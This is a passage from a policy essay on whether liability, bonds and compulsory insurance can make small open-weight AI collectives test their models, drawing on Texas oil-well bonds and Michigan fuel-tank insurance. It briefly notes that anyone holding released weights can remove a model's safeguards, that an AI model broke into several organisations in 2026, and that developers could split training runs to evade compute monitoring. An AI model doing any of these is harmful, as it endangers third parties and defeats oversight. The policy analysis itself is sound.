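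The protection would also take little from the collective's victims, who could recover at most $1 million anyway, but victims of a rich developer might lose their only realistic chance of compensation. The public therefore gives up a lot in Ball's exchange mainly when ordinary liability already influences the developer.

### Developers a licence cannot reach

An approval process would work well for a firm like Nvidia or Amazon, which has offices, staff and other products to protect. It could also work for a small company or a collective with a known core team. Regulation would add most in these last two cases, because the developers may be unable to pay for a disaster but a judge can still order them to stop.

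An anonymous network would not apply for a licence, and a group abroad might not need one under its own country's law. The Tornado Cash prosecutions illustrate the difficulty. American authorities arrested Storm in Washington State, and a Dutch court convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, in 2024. American prosecutors also charged the third founder, Roman Semenov, but he was not in custody at the time of Storm's trial. The central programs kept running after the arrests, as downloaded weights would.

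Licensing could make developers harder to find. A founder who expects a refusal can publish under a false name, and one who fears prison has more reason to do so than one who fears losing $1 million. Developers are most likely to use their real names if regulators approve harmless models quickly and do not punish applicants for revealing a problem.

Collectives also make it harder to decide when to require permission. A firm can keep finished weights on its own computers while it waits for an answer. If a regulator had refused permission after Covenant-72B finished training, it would have had to stop Covenant AI and every contributor with a copy from uploading the model.

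## Whether a collective with little money can release a dangerous model

Developers who cannot pay damages would be a small problem if only rich firms could build dangerous models, because those firms could pay for most of the harm. A collective could get a dangerous model by training one from scratch or by adapting one that a rich firm has released.

### Training a model from scratch

Computers that train a model together normally share their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

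The contributors to Covenant-72B shared results less often and sent much less data each time. Lidin and colleagues report that each contributor's machines ran 30 training steps before uploading anything. They then uploaded only 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded, and the software carried the rest over to later rounds. This made uploads more than 146 times smaller, so contributors spent only about 70 seconds exchanging results after every 20 minutes of training.

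Gauntlet, the program that checked the uploads, measured how well the model predicted a sample of text with and without each contributor's changes. It also penalised anyone whose changes helped more with random text than with their own assigned portion, since that suggested copying. These checks protect the model's quality rather than the public, so changes that made the model better at writing destructive software would pass as long as they improved its predictions.

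The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four multiple-choice tests. K2 and Llama 2 were trained in ordinary data centres, and INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet in an earlier run.

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion parameters) | Llama 2 (70 billion) | INTELLECT-1 (10 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
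| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |

Covenant-72B roughly matches the two data-centre models, K2 and Llama 2, although Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text. Its chat version scored higher than both on competition mathematics but lower than K2 on school word problems (64 per cent against 79). However, Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and matching it in 2026 does not make a model dangerous. None of these tests measures hacking or other harmful skills.

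A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which gives about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The threshold in the ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute's model bill, is 10^26 operations, roughly 200 times as much.

The computing was still expensive. Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that one contributor's eight processors cost about $50 an hour. The settings that Lidin and colleagues used imply about 93,000 accepted uploads, each representing about 21 minutes of work. At $50 an hour, the accepted work would have cost about $1.6 million, or about $2.4 million including the uploads that Gauntlet rejected.

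A collective with $1 million could not have paid for this much computing, but the contributors supplied it themselves. A collective can therefore train a larger model than it could afford with its own assets, and victims cannot recover the money that contributors spent on computing.

### Larger runs since Covenant-72B

After Covenant AI left Bittensor, Steeves promised a much larger model. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* quotes him as writing "We are going to train 1 Trillion", meaning a trillion parameters. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* gave the target date as mid-to-late May 2026.

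There is no sign that this run took place. The subnet instead spent June to August on Teutonic-I, which has 8.6 billion parameters. Its planned successor has about 110 billion. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes an untrained starting version of that model with random parameters.

Teutonic-I shows that a model's size is a poor guide to its ability. Dendrite Holdings reports an average score of 62 per cent for it across 11 tests, compared with 58 per cent for Covenant-72B, which has eight times as many parameters.

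Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but had far less training. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, trained it on 48 rented processors for about two days, then stopped because of the cost. At the lowest price Cruz gives, the run would have cost about $2,900. The public could not join the run, but the method splits the model between machines, so each participant needs only one processor, at about $1.25 an hour. If Macrocosmos can open such runs to the public, as it plans to, people with much less money could take part.

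A non-profit has trained a larger model without relying on volunteers' computers. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports that the Marin project finished the main training of a model with 535 billion parameters on 5 November 2026. The model uses only 23 billion parameters at a time, which reduces the computing it needs. Marin had ten full-time staff, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation donated the computing, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). At Covenant-72B's cost per operation, that computing would have cost about $9 million.

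| Model | Parameters in use at a time | Training text, in tokens | Estimated operations | Distance below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | About 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 200 times |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | About 150,000 times |
| Marin 535B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | About 40 times |

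The table omits Teutonic-I because its contributors chose their own data and Dendrite Holdings gives no total for the tokens they used. Covenant-72B therefore remains the largest completed decentralised run whose computing can be estimated. Teutonic-I would have needed about nine trillion tokens to match Covenant-72B's computing.

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that decentralised training runs used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest models, but that their scale was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. To judge how long this growth could last, it used other networks as a comparison. A network as powerful as Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, and one with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10^27.

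Even so, Epoch AI thought decentralised developers were unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing this decade. Progress seems to have slowed in 2026. The earlier trend of twenty-fold growth would have produced a training run of about 10^25 operations by the end of the year, and no known run comes close.

### Adapting a model that a rich firm has released

A collective that starts from released weights benefits from the computing a rich firm has already paid for. It also starts close to the frontier. On 1 September 2026, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leading closed model on a broad index of tests, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026). Mozilla also cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average.

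The gap is similar for long tasks. Mozilla estimated that open models take about 4.4 months to catch up with closed ones in the length of task they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Closed models could handle tasks of eight to twelve hours, and both kinds could handle shorter ones. Some gaps were much wider. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a very long text, a leading closed model scored 89 per cent and a leading open one 41 per cent.

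Running such a model also takes equipment. The best model that fit on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best that fit on a single processor scored 23 points below. A criminal with a modest budget could therefore use a strong open model, though not quite the strongest.

*Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes how the company Paper Instruments gave GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model, further training in finance, law and other office work. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The trained model scored 4.1 points higher on average across six benchmarks. On the company's own set of tasks, it beat Claude Fable 5, a leading closed model, and cost $0.13 a task compared with $8.19. Most of its ability came from the original model, but the extra training let it outperform some much more expensive competitors on particular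 kinds of work.

Reinforcement learning also suits scattered computers, because much of the work is generating attempts, which requires little communication between machines. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by retraining an existing 32-billion-parameter model on more than 800 machines. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether the decentralised method was the cause.

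*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) explains why post-training is hard for groups with little money. Few good datasets for reinforcement learning are public, and the free software is less mature than what leading companies use. Commercial developers can buy data and hire large engineering teams. Snowball, a smaller model that Marin trained from scratch, is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

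A collective that adapts an existing model faces the same shortages when it tries to improve that model, but the model keeps any dangerous abilities it already had. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. Adaptation is therefore the more plausible way for a poor group to release a dangerous model in the near future. Victims of an adapted model may also have a claim against the rich firm that made the original.

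### What computing thresholds miss

A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover neither Covenant-72B nor Marin's largest model. This matters because dangerous abilities may not always take more computing than that. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 operations, and that some of these advanced the frontier.

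backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. The post argues that this is bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement covers most Claude models, not all of them, and that the strongest may have used more. Whether a threshold of 10^26 is too high then depends on which models first have the dangerous abilities, and Anthropic's figure does not settle that.

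A fixed threshold also covers fewer capable models as training methods improve. Hall reports that one of Marin's newer designs trained 3.6 times as fast in practice as the team's older one. If other developers made similar gains, models that once took 10^26 operations to train could fall well below the threshold.

A law that counted only the computing used to adapt a model would also exclude most derivative models, because adaptation can take very little computing. Even the ARCH Act, which covers derivatives of the largest base models, would not cover a dangerous derivative of a base model below its threshold.

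Some developers might also hide how much computing they use. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could divide one large run among several cloud companies, none of which would see the whole. This is easier with methods that require less frequent communication between computers. The companies would have to share information to detect it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies base voluntary limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would not have reflected anything Paper Instruments added. Testing the finished model's capabilities avoids this problem, but somebody has to pay for the tests and decide which models need them.

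### What one more release adds

Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI lags far behind the frontier and society can develop good enough defences.

Marginal risk could greatly change the running example. Suppose that nine times out of ten the criminal could have done the same damage with another public model. Releasing the untested model then adds only $0.2 million of expected harm instead of $2 million. Testing would halve that, saving $0.1 million, which is less than the $0.5 million the test costs. The developer could also argue in court that the disaster would have happened anyway.

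The best evidence that collectives add little risk is how far their models lag behind the leading ones. Covenant-72B, which a collective trained, performed about as well as a model from 2023. Criminals also have many better open-weight models to choose from. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, had open weights.

Recent evidence also suggests that a new release could add a lot. Ultramarine shows that training a cheap model for particular work can bring it close to the best models, or past them. A group that trained a model for a harmful purpose might achieve a similar gain, which tests of general ability could miss. An OpenAI model broke into several organisations in July 2026, so AI can already do this kind of damage. If open models lag by the usual four months, some will have similar general ability by the end of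 the year. That timing is uncertain because OpenAI was still testing the model, which may have been ahead of the public ones.

Marginal risk is a reasonable basis for deciding whether one collective should test one model, but a weaker basis for general rules. If ten similar models are public, withdrawing any one would change little, so each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the ten together may account for the entire risk.

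While rich firms keep publishing strong models, anything a collective trains from scratch will probably add little to what is already available. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to matter more if established developers stop releasing weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Under a ban, people would keep the weights they already had, but those would become outdated, and collectives might become the main source of new ones.

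### Evidence that would settle the question

An experiment could measure marginal risk. Researchers would give two groups of similarly skilled people the same harmful task in a safe, simulated setting. One group would use the best open models already available, and the other would also have the collective's new model. If the second group did no better, the release would add little risk of that kind. The researchers would also have to test adapted versions, because criminals could modify the model before using it.

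Investigations of real attacks could also help if they established which model the attacker used and whether an older one would have worked as well. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety.

It is still unclear whether a collective that trains models from scratch can keep up with the firms that publish weights. If contributors finish training Teutonic-II and it matches the best open models of its size, the claim that only rich organisations can build such models will be much harder to defend.

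## Whether insurers can price the risk and check precautions

Compulsory insurance would push a collective to test its model only if the insurer could tell whether it had done so. Scholars disagree about how well insurers can check precautions, and much of the debate concerns insurers' record in covering cyberattacks. Releasing a model's weights makes checking harder, because an insurer can examine the model before release but cannot monitor what people do with it afterwards.

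### When insurance makes customers more careful

Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh moral hazard. An insurer can charge careless customers more, inspect them, insist on certain precautions, or make them pay the first part of any loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout argues that these efforts can do the most good where customers would otherwise take too little care, for instance because they could not pay for the harm or are racing competitors. A collective with $1 million is clearly such a customer, because it could not pay for a larger harm.

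Insurers that can price the risk and check precautions may not make the effort. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Specialist insurers tend to reduce losses more than general ones, and so do mutuals, which are owned by their customers. Clear and strict liability also helps, because when liability depends on proof of carelessness, an insurer can sometimes save more money by helping a customer hide the evidence than by helping the customer reduce the risk.

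Insurers struggle with harm that appears long after they sell a policy. By then the insured company may have dissolved, so it cannot pay its share of the loss or face a higher premium the next year. Insurers also struggle with crime, because criminals change their methods. The hospital attack could involve both problems.

Trout concludes that insurance could do a lot of good in frontier AI, but not by default. The paper recommends requiring only a few leading developers to insure against specific catastrophes, for at least about $2 billion each. It would also bar them from using their own insurance subsidiaries, which would push them to form a mutual insurer with the staff to study those risks. Trout expects much less from requiring many developers to buy about $100 million of cover, since insurers would spread their attention thinly and wait for claims before working out what to charge.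 Making every small collective buy $100 million of cover would look more like this second plan, so Trout's optimism about the first does not apply.

### The record of cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the failures of cyber insurers. They recount that the US Department of Homeland Security met experts in 2012 to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which defences worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. The market grew, but it did not spread good security in this way.

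In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff draw their main evidence from how cyber insurers assess customers. Most rely on long questionnaires, which miss important details. A company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. It can also report using multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) while forgetting to switch it on for old accounts. Because the answers reveal so little, most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, and better security earns no discount. Schwarcz and Wolff add that brokers and clients press insurers to keep assessments light, and an insurer that insists on a thorough one may lose the customer.

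Insurers also lacked data because companies kept many attacks secret. Insurers did not expect the surge in 2019 and 2020 of ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, and they doubled or tripled many premiums in response. An insurer may not learn which defences failed even after it pays a claim, because the lawyers it supplies sometimes keep those facts out of the record in case someone sues.

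Trout replied in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire, and they agree on requiring some defences, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI cover but did not fund the research. Neither side bases its argument on a measurement of how many attacks companies would have suffered without insurance.

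Trout's strongest figures concern profit. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims on American cyber policies came to only 32.4 per cent of premiums. One of the largest NotPetya claims, from the drug company Merck, was on property policies, which weakens this evidence. An insurer can also profit by charging the right amount on average without knowing which customers are careful.

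Trout accepts that last point but argues that even crude premiums restrain risky activity, because they rise as a company does more business. That makes sense for a firm that sells access to its model. But a collective that gives its model away may have no revenue however many people download it, so a premium based on revenue would hardly discourage it from releasing models.

### AI cover in late 2026

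Most standard business policies do not mention AI, so they may cover it by accident. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how insurers are ending this "silent AI" cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the wording many American insurers use, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies, which would normally pay if a business injured a member of the public. The exclusion removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, including models that write code. It would probably apply to deaths in the hospital attack.

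CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG among those seeking them. It also cites an April report that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. One proposed exclusion, from W.R. Berkley, applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a victim's allegation of AI use alone could remove cover.

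An insurer need not use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. A collective with an ordinary policy might therefore have some cover, but might not find out until someone sued.

A small specialist market is growing alongside the exclusions. Armilla insures against AI errors and poor performance for up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Munich Re pays when an AI system performs worse than an agreed target. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. According to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026), the policy covers third-party claims when, for example, an agent exceeds its authority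 or produces unsafe output.

These products mainly serve businesses that use AI. AXA XL comes closer to what a collective would need, because it extends its cyber policies to companies that develop their own generative models. But the extension covers tampering with training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act, not injuries to strangers. No insurer appears to sell a policy that covers releasing model weights.

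Leading developers cannot buy enough cover either. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's IPO filing warns that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

Low limits would give a collective less reason to test even if insurers could check everything. In the running example, the test costs $0.5 million and reduces the fair premium by 1 per cent of the policy limit, so a lower limit means a smaller saving.

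| Policy limit | Fair premium, tested | Fair premium, untested | Saving from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $0.25 million | $0.5 million | $0.25 million |
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| $100 million | $1 million | $2 million | $1 million |

With a $25 million policy, the collective would save money by skipping the test and paying the higher premium, which it could afford. With a $50 million policy, the premium saving from testing would only equal the cost of the test. So if a legislature lowered the required cover to what specialists now sell, models could be released insured but untested. Insurers could prevent this by refusing to cover untested models, but a competitor could profitably insure the developers they turned away.

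### What an insurer could check before an open release

Open developers have one advantage over closed ones here. CSIS describes a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that restricted access to the most advanced models leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A collective could give the insurer its weights, and the insurer could then run the tests itself instead of trusting a questionnaire. The insurer could also record a digital fingerprint of the tested file and compare it with the published file's fingerprint to confirm that the collective released the same model.

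The insurer would have to test more than the model as released, because other people can retrain it. The insurer could try to remove the safeguards itself and base the premium on how dangerous the resulting model was. But it could only try the methods it knew about, and people who invented better ones could still get the weights and use those methods on them.

Checking whether a developer removed dangerous material from the training data depends on the developer's records. An inspector could have searched the data assigned to Covenant-72B's contributors, but not the undocumented data used to train Teutonic-I. For a model like Teutonic-I, an insurer could retrain a copy on a small amount of dangerous material and see how quickly it gained the dangerous abilities it had lacked.

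An insurer could also check a staged release. The collective might offer its model through a website for three months before publishing the weights, and give hospital security teams early access. The insurer could cover the trial period and read the records of attempted misuse before quoting a price for the full release. This would work less well if every contributor held a copy of the weights, as in the Covenant-72B run, because any of them could publish early.

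Most of an insurer's usual methods stop working once the weights are public. The start-up Harbor, which raised $10 million in October 2026, wants to monitor every AI agent a customer runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Nobody can do this for copies that strangers have downloaded. A cyber insurer can also require a customer to add a new defence when it renews its policy, but a collective that has already released its model may never need another policy. Cancelling the existing policy would not take the weights offline, and it would leave victims without cover.

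#### Why checking afterwards is not enough

An insurer might prefer to investigate only after a disaster, so that it doesn't have to inspect every release. Shavell points out in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* that this can work as well as checking in advance. The insurer sells a policy that is void if the customer was careless, so being careful protects the customer from having to pay the damages itself.

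The threat of refusing to pay enforces a precaution only if the customer has something left to lose. Suppose the collective spends its whole $1 million on a policy that requires the test, then skips the test. If a disaster follows, the insurer refuses to pay, and the collective has nothing left for a court to take. The volunteers lose nothing by skipping $0.5 million worth of work, and the families get no compensation. A legislature could make the insurer pay the families anyway, but the insurer could not recover the money from the collective. An insurer covering a judgment-proof developer therefore has to check before release that the test was done.

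The insurer's check can deter faking even if it misses some fakes. For example, a start-up might save $0.5 million of work by faking the test, but pay a premium of $2 million instead of $1 million if the insurer noticed. It would then run the real test if the insurer caught more than half of all fakes. A questionnaire probably would not catch that many, but repeating part of the test on the actual weights might.

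### Rare disasters and shared flaws

An insurer that knows which precautions a developer took must still work out how much they reduce the risk, and learning this from claims data would take far too long. If testing cut the risk of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent per release, an insurer would need to observe about 2,300 tested and 2,300 untested releases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. It should expect about 69 disasters among those releases, costing $6.9 billion in total.

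An insurer would have to estimate risks from tests and models of how an attack might unfold. Trout thinks this is feasible, and notes that AI systems are much cheaper to stress-test than nuclear plants. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers had very little data but estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor. That turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had put the figure at once in 20,000 years. This is good evidence that insurers can estimate an average risk. To offer a discount for testing, however, an insurer also has to know how much safer one model is than another.

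Shared flaws are a separate problem. Suppose an insurer covered a hundred tested models for $100 million each, and each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the risks were independent, the insurer would expect one disaster and could pay for it out of $100 million in fair premiums. But if all hundred came from the same base model, and there was a 1 per cent chance that criminals would find a flaw that worked on every one, the insurer would usually pay nothing but could owe $10 billion at once.

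The insurer would need about $9.9 billion more than it collected in fair premiums to be able to pay. If keeping that money available for a year cost five percentage points in lost returns, as in the earlier bond example, the cost would be almost $500 million, or about $5 million per policy. Each developer would then pay $6 million instead of $1 million. An untested model would cost nearly $7 million to insure, so testing would still save almost $1 million, but only for developers who could afford the $6 million premium, which the collective could not.

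Real prices might be similar. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects frontier developers to pay about 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and doubts that much would be available above $500 million. An insurer could reduce the danger by covering only a few models built on each base model. But collectives would probably choose from the same few strong base models, so many would then find no insurer.

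### Exclusions for deliberate misuse

Liability insurance generally does not cover harm that the customer causes on purpose. The collective did not intend the hospital attack, so this would not stop it from insuring against its own carelessness. But insurers can also exclude certain acts by other people. Many cyber insurers exclude state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. If AI liability policies copied those terms, the collective could satisfy an insurance requirement and still have no cover for an attack on a hospital.

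The exclusion would also remove the discount for testing, because an insurer saves nothing when testing prevents a disaster it would not have to pay for. A legislature would have to list the harms that insurers could not exclude, as Trout proposes for frontier developers. Insurers might then raise their prices or refuse to sell the policies.

Even without an exclusion, premiums would not reflect some harm. Schwarcz and Wolff observe that if a criminal uses a model to find a weakness and write the attack software, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. The collective's insurer does not pay for harm that nobody traces to the collective, so it would charge too little.

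### How to tell whether insurers can do the job

Researchers could test insurers by asking several to quote for two versions of the same model with identical paperwork. One version would have a durable fix, and the other would have a fix that a little retraining removes. Insurers that examined the weights should charge less for the version with the durable fix. If the quotes were the same, a developer would have no financial reason to choose that fix.

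In the running example, a verified test would also have to reduce the premium by more than $0.5 million. The policy would have to cover criminal misuse and damage to critical infrastructure, or the discount would reflect some other risk. A profitable market would not be enough evidence, since cyber insurers made money while mostly ignoring their customers' precautions.

Disasters are too rare to show whether insurers rate models correctly, but researchers could compare the ratings with smaller incidents and with dangerous abilities that outsiders find after release. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system. The database would supply some of the data for these comparisons. CSIS also recommends licensing independent organisations to verify developers' precautions. Several insurers could share an inspection, which would make a thorough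 check affordable for smaller policies.

These comparisons require an insurer willing to quote a premium for an open release. A foundation or government could run a trial by paying the premiums for a few collectives and letting insurers examine the models first. If insurers refused even then, or charged every collective the same, a law requiring insurance would in effect ban small groups from releasing models, however careful they were.

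## What happened when other risky industries had to prove they could pay

There is no record yet of how open collectives respond to a bond or insurance requirement. But American oil producers and petrol stations have faced such requirements for decades, and many of them could not pay for the worst harm they might cause. Economists have measured how these businesses reacted, and others have studied the opposite case, where companies kept their assets out of victims' reach.

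### Oil wells in Texas

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement to keep oil and salt water out of the groundwater. If the owner goes out of business first, the state has to pay. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) examines what happened when Texas made every producer post a bond against such costs.

Many Texas oil and gas producers had little to lose. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015), which contains an earlier version of the research, counted 5,302 producers in 2001, four-fifths of which had revenue below $1.4 million. The smallest firms produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas but accounted for almost all the abandoned wells and 95 per cent of rule violations. In 2001 and 2002 the state failed to collect 68 per cent of the fines it imposed, most often because the company had closed and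 had no assets.

Until 2002, a firm with a clean record could avoid the bond by paying $100 a year. The new law ended that option and required producers to have a bond of $2 for every foot of well depth, or a flat $25,000 for up to ten wells. Nearly all producers bought their bonds from insurers, which typically charged 1 to 2.5 per cent of the bond's value a year. A safe firm with ten wells would pay $250 to $625 a year. A firm that looked risky might pay 15 per cent, or $3,750, and also have to put up collateral.

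Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month the state had fixed long before. During the changeover year, which began in March 2002, Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already had bonds with similar firms that did not need them yet.

The rule drove out 5 or 6 per cent of producers, beyond the 10 per cent or so that would have left anyway. Boomhower's online appendix shows that 28 per cent of the smallest fifth of firms left that year, up from 16.5 per cent the year before, while the share among the largest fifth stayed at 7 per cent. Small firms that remained cut their output by about 5 per cent. The 2015 version of the paper adds that the firms that left had committed 42 per cent more violations per well than those that stayed. They passed 88 per cent of their leases to other producers, according to the same version, so most of the oil still reached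 the market.

Departing producers abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three afterwards. Adjusted for the number of leases these firms had operated, the fall was 65 per cent. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24 per cent, and blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well, fell by 69 per cent. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones. This is consistent with Shavell's model, since large drillers already had plenty to lose.

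The blowout figure is less reliable than the rest. Blowouts began falling in June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, nine months before it required anyone to have a bond. Firms may have been trying to earn lower premiums, as Boomhower suggests, but something else could have changed at the same time. Compared with neighbouring Louisiana, where the rule did not apply, blowouts fell by 51 per cent, with a margin of error from about 5 to 97 per cent. The evidence on abandoned wells is much stronger, and the comparison with Louisiana barely changes the result.

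#### Why such small bonds worked

A $25,000 bond would cover only a tiny fraction of the cost of a bad blowout, which can reach tens of millions of dollars. But the state estimated that plugging a well costs $2 a foot, the same as the basic bond rate, so the owner of one well of average depth would need a $6,600 bond to guarantee a $6,600 job. Every well owner must also plug their wells eventually, and an inspector can see whether they have done it.

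Texas therefore supports the case for a small bond, which a collective forfeits if it skips its safety test, more strongly than the case for a $49 million bond against a disaster. It suggests that the small bond could work even on developers with almost no money, if someone inspects the test.

Texas also shows how such a bond can fall short of the cost it is meant to cover. A firm with 99 wells could cover them all with a $50,000 bond, although plugging them would have cost about $650,000. Costs have since risen, and NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) puts the typical cost of plugging at $20,000 to $180,000 a well. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that taxpayers were bearing a growing share of the burden, and that legislators had passed a bill requiring producers to plug wells after 15 years of inactivity.

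These findings apply to small AI companies and collectives with a known core team, because they too have little money but a regulator can find them. However, driving them out could do more harm than driving out oil producers did in Texas. One producer's oil can replace another's, but if a volunteer group stops adapting models to a minority language, a richer developer may see no reason to take over.

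### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Federal rules issued in 1988 require owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay for leaks, usually with $1 million of cover per leak. Many owners run small petrol stations that a serious leak would bankrupt. To help them, many states set up public funds that charged about $100 a tank each year, whatever its condition, and used fuel taxes to pay for most of the clean-ups.

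Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the three states using records of about 236,000 tanks.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
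| Illinois (public fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (public fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal technical standards were getting stricter. But Michigan's rate fell further than Illinois's, by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites, or almost a quarter of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

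Private insurers gave owners a reason to replace old tanks. One insurer's basic price ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner who replaced three 25-year-old tanks a year early would save about $3,300 in premiums, and paying for the work a year sooner would cost roughly $2,700. Under the public fund, the owner would save nothing by replacing them early.

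Michigan closed leakier sites than the other states did, though not a larger share of its sites. About half of its extra improvement over Illinois came from these closures. The rest came from sites that stayed open throughout, where owners removed more of their old tanks.

Only Michigan made the switch, so an unrelated change there could explain part of the difference. Michigan also started with older tanks and more leaks, which left more room for improvement. Privately insured owners may also have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt this, because inspectors check the ground whenever an owner removes a tank, and failing to report a leak can bring a fine of $11,000 a day. They still called for others to repeat the study in nine states that had since closed their funds to new claims.

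The companion paper *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) found fewer leaks in seven states after owners had to buy private insurance. Boomhower points out that the paper used statewide totals, which reveal little about individual firms.

The Michigan study compares two kinds of coverage but does not measure whether either is better than leaving owners uninsured and letting victims sue. It does support the argument that a flat fee on AI releases would not encourage testing, while a premium that depended on the test could.

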